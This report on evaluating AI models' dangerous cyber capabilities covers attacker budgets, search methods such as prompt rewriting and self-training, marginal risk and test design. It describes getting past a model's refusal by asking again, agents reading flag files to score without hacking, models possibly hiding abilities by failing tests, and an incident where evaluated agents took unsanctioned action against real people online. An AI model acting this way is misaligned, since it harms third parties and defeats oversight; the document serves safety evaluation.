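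The shares add up to 50, and neither the developer nor the search builder can gain by insisting on a particular order. This might help if two parties had agreed to split a cost, such as that of extra safeguards.

An evaluator can't tell from the split whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the threshold is a 50 percent success rate. Adding the newer model's share to the starting level gives 32.5 percent, which is below the threshold, but no attacker would have that success rate. An attacker would succeed 20 percent of the time without the search and 60 percent with it.

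The shares also depend on how the evaluator lists the parts. Suppose the search consists of a loop and a verifier, and neither does anything without the other. Listing them separately makes three parts instead of two and lowers the newer model's share from 22.5 to 18.3 points, although the attack is the same. A developer could therefore make its model look less important by dividing the rest of the system into more parts. Splitting the credit for the interaction equally is also only a convention. If a lock needs two keys, each key gets half the credit for opening it, but taking away either one keeps it shut. Similarly, a developer that controls a necessary part of the system can prevent the whole harm, whatever that part's share.

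The most useful figures for a threshold are therefore those that describe situations someone could be in. The 60 percent measures what an attacker can do with the newer model and the search, and the 35 points measure what that attacker gains from the newer model's release.

### Excluding outside help

Wei and colleagues avoid part of the attribution problem by limiting what the attacker can use. The attacker has a fixed amount of computing and gets no help from experts or stronger models, so all improvement has to come from the model itself and from feedback in the environment, such as whether an attack worked. For example, the "meta agent" that proposed new designs for the model's workflow was the model itself. When they fine-tuned the model, they left out the hints that an earlier training method gives a model about problems it has failed.

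Outside help would make it harder to tell how much of the risk comes from the model, a problem they connect to arguments about marginal risk and causation in tort law. If a hacking agent improves after an expert rewrites its instructions, the expert may deserve the credit, whereas the model's contribution is much clearer if the model rewrote the instructions itself.

One study started from an agent that solved 58 percent of 36 test tasks with one attempt at each, and the best method raised its success rate above 81 percent. The tasks came from a competition for high-school students, so the result shows how much a model can improve without help rather than how dangerous it became. The comparison also depends on what an attacker can retry, because the highest figures allow several attempts per task.

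The rule can't exclude everything that people contributed. The agent's original scaffold came from researchers at New York University, and the workflow search needed 54 practice tasks to score each new design. A real attacker would also use any help available. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can add web browsing, study failures and rewrite the instructions by hand, or use more sophisticated training methods. A stronger model could also write the scaffold, and once someone has published a good one, using it takes no expertise.

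An evaluator who follows the rule will therefore get a fairly clean measure of what the model adds by itself, but will probably underestimate what an attacker can do with it. Running the evaluation once without outside help and once with whatever the reference attacker could download would measure the two separately. If the success rate rises from 30 to 35 percent without help and to 70 percent with a public scaffold, the developer can fairly say the scaffold mattered a great deal, but it still has to plan for attackers who succeed 70 percent of the time.

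### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is the difference between that total and a baseline. In the invented example, the 60 percent success rate corresponds to absolute risk, and the 35 points that the newer model adds to the same search correspond to marginal risk.

For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that thresholds should usually refer to the increase in risk that AI causes, stated as an amount rather than a percentage. Its reason is that 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks. The same applies to gains from search. Raising the chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000 is a tenfold gain, but it may not matter to someone who can make only a few attempts. The Frontier Model Forum uses marginal risk to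 decide which dangers a safety framework should cover, favouring those where a model does more than replace similarly effective tools.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Meta gave another reason for its "uniquely enable" test, which was to avoid overstating risk just because a model had a particular ability. A model that can explain how a disease spreads, for example, may add nothing to what a library offers. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. An evaluator can compare two models on the same tasks without knowing how many people would attempt an attack or what damage it would do.

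The result depends on the baseline, however. GovAI lists several in use, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) separate baselines without modern AI from those that include the riskiest models already available. They find that developers do not consistently specify which they use. If a skilled person with 2023 technology succeeded 5 percent of the time on the invented tasks, the newer model with search would score 55 points above that baseline but only 35 points above the older model with search.

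A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large increase. Suppose the older model with search succeeds 25 percent of the time, and each later model adds 5 points. The seventh later model reaches 60 percent, although each one improved on what was already available by only 5 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk can rise unnoticed this way. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes the same criticism of frameworks that ask whether a model "uniquely" enables harm, because comparing new models with earlier AI can make growing danger look like acceptable progress.

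Comparisons with competitors create a further problem, because each company can use the others' risks to excuse its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that every company might then behave recklessly on the assumption that its competitors will. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that one developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than its share of the total risk. Suppose that three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2 percent, and removing any one developer would lower it only to 96 percent. Each developer could truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. GovAI also points out that standards could fall suddenly if one company weakened its safeguards and many others followed.

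These problems are worst for open-weight models, since each release permanently raises the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to let developers justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one. A closed model is also a poor baseline, because its developer can still block dangerous requests or withdraw the model. Attackers may therefore lose an ability they get from it today, whereas an equally capable open-weight release would make that ability permanent. Evaluators who compare a model with what attackers already have should count only abilities that nobody can take back.

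Some frameworks keep the advantages of a baseline while limiting these problems. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons compares a team using the model with one that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date stops the baseline from rising. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk in its Risk Reports, even where its own contribution may be small. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

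### Four candidate rules

Based on the arguments so far, a gain from search might have to meet four conditions before it counts. The search should be cheap relative to what the attacker wants to achieve, use publicly known methods, and need no rare expertise. Models that are already available should also be unable to produce the same result. Each invented case in the table fails exactly one condition.

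| Case | Cheap for the aim | Public method | No rare expertise | Beyond available models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $10 billion search for a one-in-a-trillion success | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cheap attack found with a developer's unpublished search program | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A cheap search whose verifier only a few specialists could write | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A cheap search that works as well around an older open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

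The cost condition seems right to exclude the $10 billion search, since almost nobody could pay for it and those who could would have better ways to spend the money. A fixed price limit would be too crude, because $100,000 is a lot to spend on a prank but little for a criminal who expects a ransom of $5 million. The condition is hardest to apply to attackers who don't want money, because expected earnings don't limit what they would spend.

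**Public knowledge.** Counting only public methods gives developers a clear cutoff date and protects them from blame for methods known only inside a secret laboratory. But it shouldn't excuse a developer from considering unpublished methods it knows about. Google DeepMind, for example, knew how well AlphaEvolve worked before outsiders did. A better condition would include public methods, methods the developer already knows, and extensions of either that experts can reasonably expect. A state could still have a better private method, so a threshold meant to cover state attackers would need a broader condition.

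**Expertise.** The specialist's verifier shows why this condition is needed, but whether expertise counts as "rare" has to depend on the reference attacker. A threshold for people with basic technical training should exclude a verifier that takes years of laboratory experience to write, while a threshold for a well-resourced team with several recent PhD graduates might include it. Publication can also remove the barrier, since a beginner may be able to download in minutes a scoring function that took an expert months to write. Evaluators could check this condition by asking someone with the reference attacker's skills to set up the search, using only resources the attacker could find.

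**Available models.** Requiring a model to substantially outperform those already available works badly as part of the threshold. If an older open-weight model reached 58 percent with search and a newer one reached 60 percent, the newer one would not count, even though both would exceed a 50 percent threshold. Two companies that released equally dangerous models at about the same time could each use the other's model as an excuse. The comparison still matters for deciding what to do, because safeguards on the newer model would prevent very little harm if attackers could switch to the older one. A government can also learn from it that one developer can no longer control the danger.

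The threshold should include the first three conditions, adjusted in these ways, because they describe what a realistic attacker can do with a model. The comparison with available models should come later, in the decision about safeguards. A developer would then have to state openly that its model had reached the threshold and explain why this changed little.

### When low-compute work is negligible

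In another part of AI policy, some researchers ignore an activity if it uses little computing. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, November 17, 2026) proposes a definition for rules that would slow AI progress by restricting how much computing companies use to improve their models. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that is simple to apply and still works when companies relabel their work to avoid it. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. But they treat "computationally non-intensive activities" as negligible, so it matters little how the definition classifies them.

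Cheap search looks like a counterexample because it uses so little computing. Each method in Wei and colleagues' comparison had eight hours on one advanced chip. For a company with 100,000 such chips, that is one part in 300,000 of a day's computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for checking such limits, suggests that companies describe perhaps 30 of their non-capabilities projects, sampled at random in proportion to the computing each used. A project that used one part in 300,000 of the computing in that category would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sampled.

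The assumption may still be reasonable for the purpose of slowing AI progress, because a small search can save many times the compute it uses without much affecting the overall pace. If a search uses a thousandth as much compute as a training run and reduces that run's compute by 1 percent, it saves ten times what it used, but the run still needs 99 percent as much compute as before. AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training was about that size. A counterexample would require one small search to find a much better training method, or many searches to produce gains that build on each other while using little compute in total. Dean and Larsen allow for this kind of problem when they write that the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't get large gains from work outside it. They would also count any experiment to improve algorithms as capabilities work, so an in-house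 search for faster training would fall under the limit if the company reported it correctly.

The assumption fails for capability thresholds. A limit on computing is meant to control the total effect of thousands of projects, but a capability threshold is meant to catch a single dangerous ability, which may take only one successful search. That search may also happen outside the developer's own research. Dean and Larsen's accounts would record a customer's search on the company's servers as ordinary customer use, and would omit a search run with an open-weight model on someone's own computer. In a capability test, a low price is a reason to examine a search more closely, because more people can afford to run it.

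## Choosing an attacker's budget and running the test

An evaluator has to describe an attacker before deciding how much to search, because whether a search is cheap depends on who is paying for it. The description of the attacker also determines the rest of the test.

1. Name the reference attacker, with a goal and a level of skill.
2. Fix the attacker's access to the model, budget and time.
3. Choose the search methods that this attacker could use.
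4. Tune these methods on one set of tasks.
5. Measure success on other tasks that played no part in the tuning.
6. Raise the budget until the gains level off.
7. Report a curve of success against cost.

### The reference attacker

According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a test of dangerous capabilities measures what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting with a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how, and designing the evaluation around it. An evaluator who starts with convenient tasks instead may get a precise score that doesn't apply to any real attacker.

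The table shows what the description has to settle, using an invented criminal group that wants to break into a company's network.

| What to fix | Example | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Two good programmers with no security training | Public search programs and scaffolds only |
| Access | A copy of the model's weights | No safeguards, and no limit on requests |
| Budget | $5,000 per victim | A ceiling on all computing, including practice |
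| Time | One month | A ceiling on the length of the search |
| Target | A private copy of the victim's software, then the live network | Retries on the copy, one attempt on the network |

Access matters because safeguards can hide an ability that a determined attacker would still reach. Weak safeguards may fail against even a simple search. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks, but asking again was enough to get past the refusal. If the reference attacker can ask again, an evaluator shouldn't record one refusal as a failure.

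The budget should be set in money, as in a comparison between two models, because token prices vary so much. The Decoder reports that one attempt at a simulated company network, using 100 million tokens, cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek.

The evaluator also has to decide what the budget covers. Wei and colleagues separate the computing an attacker uses to improve an agent beforehand from the computing used in the attack itself. An attacker can spread the cost of improving the agent over many victims. Spending $4,000 on a better agent takes up most of a $5,000 budget for one victim, but adds only $40 per victim if the attacker targets a hundred companies.

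One test can cover several reference attackers if the evaluator records how much each success cost. A success that cost $30 counts for every attacker who has at least $30 to spend and could have used the same methods. The evaluator can therefore run the test at the largest budget of interest and use the recorded costs to work out the results for smaller ones.

### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

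A Princeton-led study by Wei and colleagues, published in May 2025, follows most of these steps on a small scale. Their attacker had 8 GPU-hours on advanced AI chips (H100s), at a total cost of less than $36. The agent combined Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, with a public scaffold for hacking exercises. The researchers removed the scaffold's option to give up so that the agent would keep working on hard tasks.

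The exercises were of a kind known as capture the flag, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, for example by breaking a weak code. A program can check the flag immediately, so the verifier is close to perfect. Wei and colleagues used three sets:

- InterCode CTF, 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students
- NYU CTF, 200 tasks from a yearly competition at New York University
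- Cybench, 40 tasks from four other competitions

The study tested repeated and longer attempts on all three sets, but tested the other methods and compared costs only on InterCode CTF. Its best-known figures therefore come from high-school problems.

Ten of the InterCode tasks were unusable. Seven relied on competition servers, several of which had shut down; two required the agent to read images, and one lacked a file. With these tasks included, no agent could have scored above 90 percent, and the faults would have looked like limits of the model. To measure difficulty, Wei and colleagues ran the original agent ten times on each of the other 90 tasks. They sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels and drew from every level to form a practice set of 54 tasks and a test set of 36.

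The original agent had a success rate of 0.58 on the test set, with one attempt per task and up to 20 rounds per attempt. A round is one action by the agent and the computer's response. The budget covered the whole test set, so the best method's gain of more than 40 percent cost about a dollar per task.

| Method | Weights | What the budget allowed | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Frozen | 33 attempts per task | Each additional attempt helped less |
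| More rounds per attempt | Frozen | 5 attempts of 50 rounds | The agent got stuck repeating one command |
| Rewriting the prompt after a failure | Frozen | 15 attempts | Needs a target that the attacker can reset |
| Redesigning the workflow | Frozen | About 2 GPU-hours per redesign | Practice scores were too noisy to guide the search well |
| Self-training | Changed | 7.1 GPU-hours to train and test, then at most 3 attempts | Too much training made the answers less varied |

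Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked best. The model read the record of its failed attempt and wrote a short note with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The budget allowed fewer than half as many of these attempts as it did with plain repetition, but they solved more tasks. An evaluator who measures only pass@k with the same prompt each time will underestimate an attacker who rewrites the prompt.

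Self-training needs to be reported separately because the model is no longer frozen. After training five times on its own 33 successful practice attempts, the model did better than the original on the test set, however many attempts it had. After ten passes, it did better on its first attempt at the practice tasks, but with many attempts it did worse than the five-pass model because its answers had become more alike. An attacker who trains a model too heavily can therefore make a later search less effective.

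The results also depend on whether the attacker can reset the target. With only one attempt at a live system, the attacker can't try again or rewrite the prompt after a failure. Allowing more rounds within that attempt helped up to 40 rounds, which took 2.53 GPU-hours, but not beyond that. Apart from adding rounds, the attacker had to prepare on practice tasks, which used most of the budget. An evaluator should report results for live and resettable targets separately, because an average would not accurately describe either.

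The study's margins of error account for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. With only 36 tasks, that choice could move a score of 58 percent by up to 16 points in either direction. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder is also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The study shows that spending a dollar per task can make a large difference, but not how much the same methods would help a current model on a hard target.

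Even so, it tested more kinds of search than developers' own hacking tests did at the time. Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task for its o3 model and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither company's test let the model rewrite its prompt after a failure, redesign its workflow or train on its successes.

### Newer models and larger budgets

The closest tests of newer models come from AISI and cover longer runs and repeated answers, but not the other three methods. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones.

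McFadyen and colleagues provide a way to decide whether a curve has levelled off. They compare success at the full budget with success at half of it:

growth at the limit = (success at full budget − success at half budget) / log₁₀(2).

Growth at the limit is the gain from the last doubling of the token budget, converted into a gain per tenfold increase. A curve counts as level if this growth is below one percentage point. If success rises from 60 to 61.5 percent over the last doubling, growth at the limit is 5 points, so the curve is still climbing. On 71 hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, the curves for all ten models tested were still climbing.

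The rule is stricter than the data can support. The last doubling has to add less than 0.3 points, but with five runs on each of 71 tasks, one success adds 0.28 points, so two late successes among 355 runs are enough to make a curve count as still climbing. An evaluator with fewer runs should look at the whole curve rather than rely on the last doubling.

A curve can level off before the model reaches its limit. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level, while Mythos Preview stopped at a high one, probably because it had little left to gain. The test setup can also flatten the curve if an agent hits a turn limit, runs out of time or loses track of its earlier work. To keep agents from losing track, McFadyen and colleagues had the scaffold replace older parts of a conversation with a summary once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. Wei and colleagues found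 that their model's context window sometimes limited long attempts.

Wei and colleagues recommend raising the budget until the gains stop, and showing that they have stopped. If the evaluator has defined a reference attacker, it is also reasonable to stop when that attacker would run out of money. If performance is still rising at that point, the result depends heavily on the choice of budget, and the evaluator should report that an attacker with somewhat more money would do better.

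The length of a task gives a rough starting point for the token budget. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. A minute's work takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. If the limit is too low, the longest tasks fail first, and these may be the most dangerous.

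The token limit can greatly change a headline number. AISI estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For the best models in its study, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI has still used the lower limit and a simple scaffold for some tests, because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a time. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do. The low limit is useful for comparing models over time, but a poor choice for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

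An attacker can also divide the same tokens in different ways. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. An attacker could split the 50 million tokens into 25 short runs. If every task had a 5 percent chance on each short run, the attacker would succeed 72 percent of the time. But if the model always solved one task in twenty and never the others, the success rate would still be 5 percent. The evaluator has to look at individual tasks to tell which case is closer.

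Irregular's cost-per-success measure helps with this choice. It divides the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular found that on hard tasks, this figure first fell as the token limit on each run increased, because more runs succeeded. It then rose, because the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong. An attacker who can start again would set the limit near the point where the cost per success is lowest.

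A large developer can afford these tests. With a limit of 50 million tokens, runs cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550. Each additional model, scaffold and search method adds to the total, and runs on a hard target can cost much more.

### Costs on a hardened network

AISI's December 2026 report on Zero Energy, its hardened range, shows what a current model can do with a modest budget. The range took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

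| Model | Runs solved | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

With no spending limit, the two Astra models look equally capable. With a limit of $200 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved the range at least half the time, but GPT-6 Astra would have solved it in at most 5 of its 11 completed runs. With a limit of $40, GPT-6.2 Astra would not have solved it at all, because its fastest run cost about $50. A tester who set a budget that seemed generous for a single hacking exercise could have missed the ability entirely.

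A model with a true success rate of 78 percent has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times out of twelve, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. For most thresholds the difference between 78 and 100 percent hardly matters, because an attacker with a 78 percent chance of success for a few hundred dollars is already dangerous.

The test conditions matter more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models had their cyber safeguards switched off, that no security team was watching the network, and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Testing without safeguards is right for modelling an attacker who has stolen the weights or found a way past the safeguards, but not for modelling an ordinary customer. An unmonitored network is a fair model of some small companies, but a good security team would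 have had 15 hours to notice a typical attack. The head start doesn't reflect an advantage any real attacker would have, so it would be best to correct the error and run the test again.

### How much the scaffold matters

A developer may worry that outsiders will build a much better scaffold than its own evaluators did. The evidence on this is mixed. METR tests how well AI agents work on their own, and its time horizon measures the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares its standard scaffolds with two that large companies had refined for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than with METR's scaffold, and GPT-5 did no better with OpenAI's Codex.

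Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, got a very different result with hacking. It tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness (another word for a scaffold) then closed the gap. Someone who saw only the original ranking would have concluded that controlling access to one model was enough.

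Both results could be right. METR started with scaffolds that already worked well for software tasks, so there may have been little left to improve. A scaffold helps more when it supplies something the model lacks, such as a way to keep track of a long attack. The tasks also differed, and METR compared only two models. We therefore can't assume that scaffolds no longer matter, or that a new one will always greatly improve a model's performance.

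A practical test would use at least two scaffolds. One should be simple and stay the same from model to model, so that evaluators can compare results over time. The other should be the best public scaffold for the task that the reference attacker could run. If the two give similar results, further work on scaffolds is probably a poor use of money. If the results differ a lot, the evaluator has reason to try more scaffolds, because an even better one may exist.

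### Reporting a curve

The result should show success at several levels of spending. Here is an invented example for a threshold of 50 percent.

| Spending per task | Success on a live target | Success on a target the attacker can reset |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 25% |
| $10 | 26% | 45% |
| $100 | 28% | 60% |
| $1,000 | 28% | 64% |

An attacker with $10 doesn't reach the threshold on either kind of target. An attacker with $100 reaches it only on a target that can be reset. More money makes almost no difference on a live target, so a richer attacker would have to find another method or build a better copy of the target to practice on. A regulator who disagrees with the developer's choice of attacker can use another row of the table without asking for a new test.

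McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low budgets show what attackers with few resources could do, while results at high budgets show what well-funded attackers could do. Readers can learn little about either from a single score at a medium budget.

A curve is only useful if readers know how the evaluator produced it. The report should give the model version, the scaffold, the safeguards, the number of runs, the price of tokens on the day, and the cost of tuning and failed searches. It should also describe the feedback the model received, because if the evaluator tells the model when an answer is correct, the curve applies only to attackers who could find this out for themselves.

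The rule for choosing the final answer can also change the score. In tests without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most sets of tasks, and fell most on medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The rule made no difference on software repairs. Counting the best answer is appropriate when an attacker can try them all, but it overstates the danger when the attacker has to pick one.

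### How a test can mislead

Most mistakes in testing make a model look weaker than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that test results are a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone else may still find a way to make it succeed at a task it failed. The simplest cause of a misleading failure is too little effort by the testers. A developer with a strong commercial reason to release a model also has a reason not to test it too hard, so the attacker and budget should be fixed before anyone sees the results.

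Tuning a search on the test tasks makes it look better than it is, even without cheating. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good workflows, each of which solves any given task 60 percent of the time. If each workflow gets one run on 54 practice tasks, the highest score will be about 72 percent because the evaluator is picking the best of 20 noisy results. The same workflow will solve only about 60 percent of new tasks. Held-out tasks solve this problem only if the evaluator uses them once. Checking the test score after every change and keeping the best version inflates the test score in the same way.

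The rule about held-out tasks allows an agent to learn during an attempt. When Wei and colleagues let the model rewrite its prompt after failing a test task, the model used only information that a real attacker would have got from the same target. An evaluator who read the solution and added a hint would have broken the rule.

The model may also have seen held-out tasks during training. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the Italian consultancy noze, compares that model's scores on two versions of a test called ExploitBench. The model scored 100 percent on the original and 39 percent on a version rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months. It may have seen some of the older flaws in its training data, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the original test could no longer show whether search added anything, because the model already had the maximum score.

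**Exploiting the score.** Scoring mistakes can mislead a search for attacks, as they did the mathematical searches. In InterCode CTF, a set of hacking exercises, a file for each task holds both its description and the correct flag, so an agent that opened this file would get full marks without hacking anything. The evaluator should keep answers where the agent can't reach them and read the records of successful runs, starting with those that were surprisingly quick or cheap. These records can be very long, and AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the full record.

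Search is unlikely to reveal an ability that a model is hiding. If the model recognises the test and deliberately fails every time, a thousand attempts will give the same result as one. But if it refuses only occasionally, another attempt may get through, as happened with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An evaluator can look for runs in which the model drops an approach that was working, or for scores on dangerous tasks that are much lower than scores on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. A score below an older model's is only a weak warning sign, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set. Fine-tuning is a stronger check. If brief training on a few correct solutions greatly raises scores on unrelated test tasks, the model may have had the ability all along. That would be a reason to distrust the frozen model's low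 score, but it wouldn't measure a gain from search, because training changes the model.

Falling token prices can make a test result out of date within a few months, even if no one invents a new method. In AISI's example, success rises from 5 percent with 2 million tokens to 30 percent with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. If the price of tokens halves, an attacker with the same money can buy twice as many and gain about 5 points. If the price falls to a tenth, the gain is about 18 points. Reporting success rates by number of tokens as well as by dollars lets readers update the results when prices change.

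Competition can lower the price of an ability faster than it lowers the price of a particular model. The Decoder reports that, on individual tasks that both models in a comparison solved reliably, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker who needs only that level of skill would have no reason to pay for Opus. The more expensive model may still be the only one that works for harder tasks, so the evaluator needs to compare prices task by task.

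### When the test itself is dangerous

A more realistic test can cause damage outside the test environment. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one challenge with several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

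The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) describes three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. These changes allowed AISI to resume most of its evaluations. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in the second week of November.

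Search makes this problem worse because it needs so many runs. In the July incident, agents acted against real targets in about 8 percent of runs. That rate came from one challenge under permissive conditions, and other tests could have much lower or higher rates. At the same rate, a search of 300 attempts would produce about 25 such runs. Someone has to monitor all 300 attempts closely enough to stop an agent before it does harm.

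Some precautions also make the test less realistic. AISI gave the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. An evaluator who removes it may record a failure on a task that an attacker could complete after looking up one technical document. Giving the agent saved copies of useful web pages would restore only part of what it lost. For the most dangerous tasks, it may be better to accept a less realistic test and report that the result is probably too low.

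Evaluators can also reduce the risk by running fewer attempts. If the threshold is a 50 percent success rate and a model succeeds in 18 of its first 20 runs, another 280 runs would add danger and expense without changing the decision. AISI offers an open-source tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. Stopping early is more reliable after many successes than after many failures, because twenty failures with a small token limit may give a stable estimate of zero even though the model would solve the task with a larger limit.

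## Leaving a margin for methods found after release

An evaluator can use only the methods that exist on the day of the test, and better ones may follow within months. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 48 percent of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, with one plain attempt at each. A year later, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos) collected the model's scores with three methods that leave the weights unchanged.

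| Method | Published | Score | Computing used, compared with one plain attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and acting | October 2022 | 57% | – |
| Reflexion: it also writes notes on its failures | March 2023 | 68% | About 30 times |
| LATS: it explores a tree of partial solutions | October 2023 | 87% | 80 to 168 times |

An evaluator who tested GPT-3.5 with the best of these methods in the spring of 2023 would have recorded 68 percent. By autumn the model could reach 87 percent, higher than the 79 percent average that four papers reported for GPT-4 with a plain prompt. Some of the gain came from using more compute, but an attacker who could afford it would have had a much more capable tool than the evaluator measured.

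A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between a measured capability and the threshold to allow for what the test missed. OpenAI's newer framework and the EU's Code of Practice both call for a margin but don't specify its size. To set one, an evaluator has to estimate how much capability an unchanged model will gain before its next test.

### Measuring gains in training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test may not mean the same as ten points on a hacking test. In Epoch AI's 2023 survey, Tom Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains on different tests into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches some score with an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach the same score. Then

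compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments. Where a small model with an enhancement had beaten a larger one without it, they divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's to get a minimum for the gain. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a trained verifier picked one. This beat a version with 175 billion weights, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26 times.

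In other cases they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A better way of training the verifier added 8 points on another mathematics test. Using 200 times as much training compute had added 20 points, so the better method was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute.

The survey sorts enhancements into five kinds. The table gives an example of each.

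| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a web browser | About 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, on HumanEval | Over 10 | None | 80 times |
| Choosing a solution | A verifier that picks from 100 | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
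| Better training data | Training on the model's own checked solutions | Over 22 | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Several of these methods fine-tune the model, so they are not search. The survey's clearest figure for search comes from AlphaCode, a programming system that filters its candidate programs with example tests. Drawing a million candidates instead of a thousand improved its performance as much as using more than 100 times the training compute would have.

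### Where the measure misleads

A high compute-equivalent gain may only mean that extra training does little for the task. If a hundred times more training compute barely raises a score, even a small improvement from search will look enormous when converted to training compute. For one mathematics test, the combined gain from better training data and majority voting came out at 1.2 million under the straight-line method. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the line probably didn't describe how scores grow.

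The line may also be based on very little data. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct. GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the training compute. At that rate, a 39-point gain is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the two models had been 20 points apart, the same calculation would have given a factor of about 90.

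The result also depends on which models the researchers compare. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave a gain of more than a factor of 9 in a family of models whose largest member was undertrained for its size. Lifland and colleagues put the gain at about 1.5 on several tasks in later research with better-trained models. Researchers tend to test a new method on tasks that suit it, which inflates the published gains.

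To use the measure for a threshold, an evaluator has to convert it back into a score. On the straight-line assumption,

gain in points = b × log₁₀(compute-equivalent gain),

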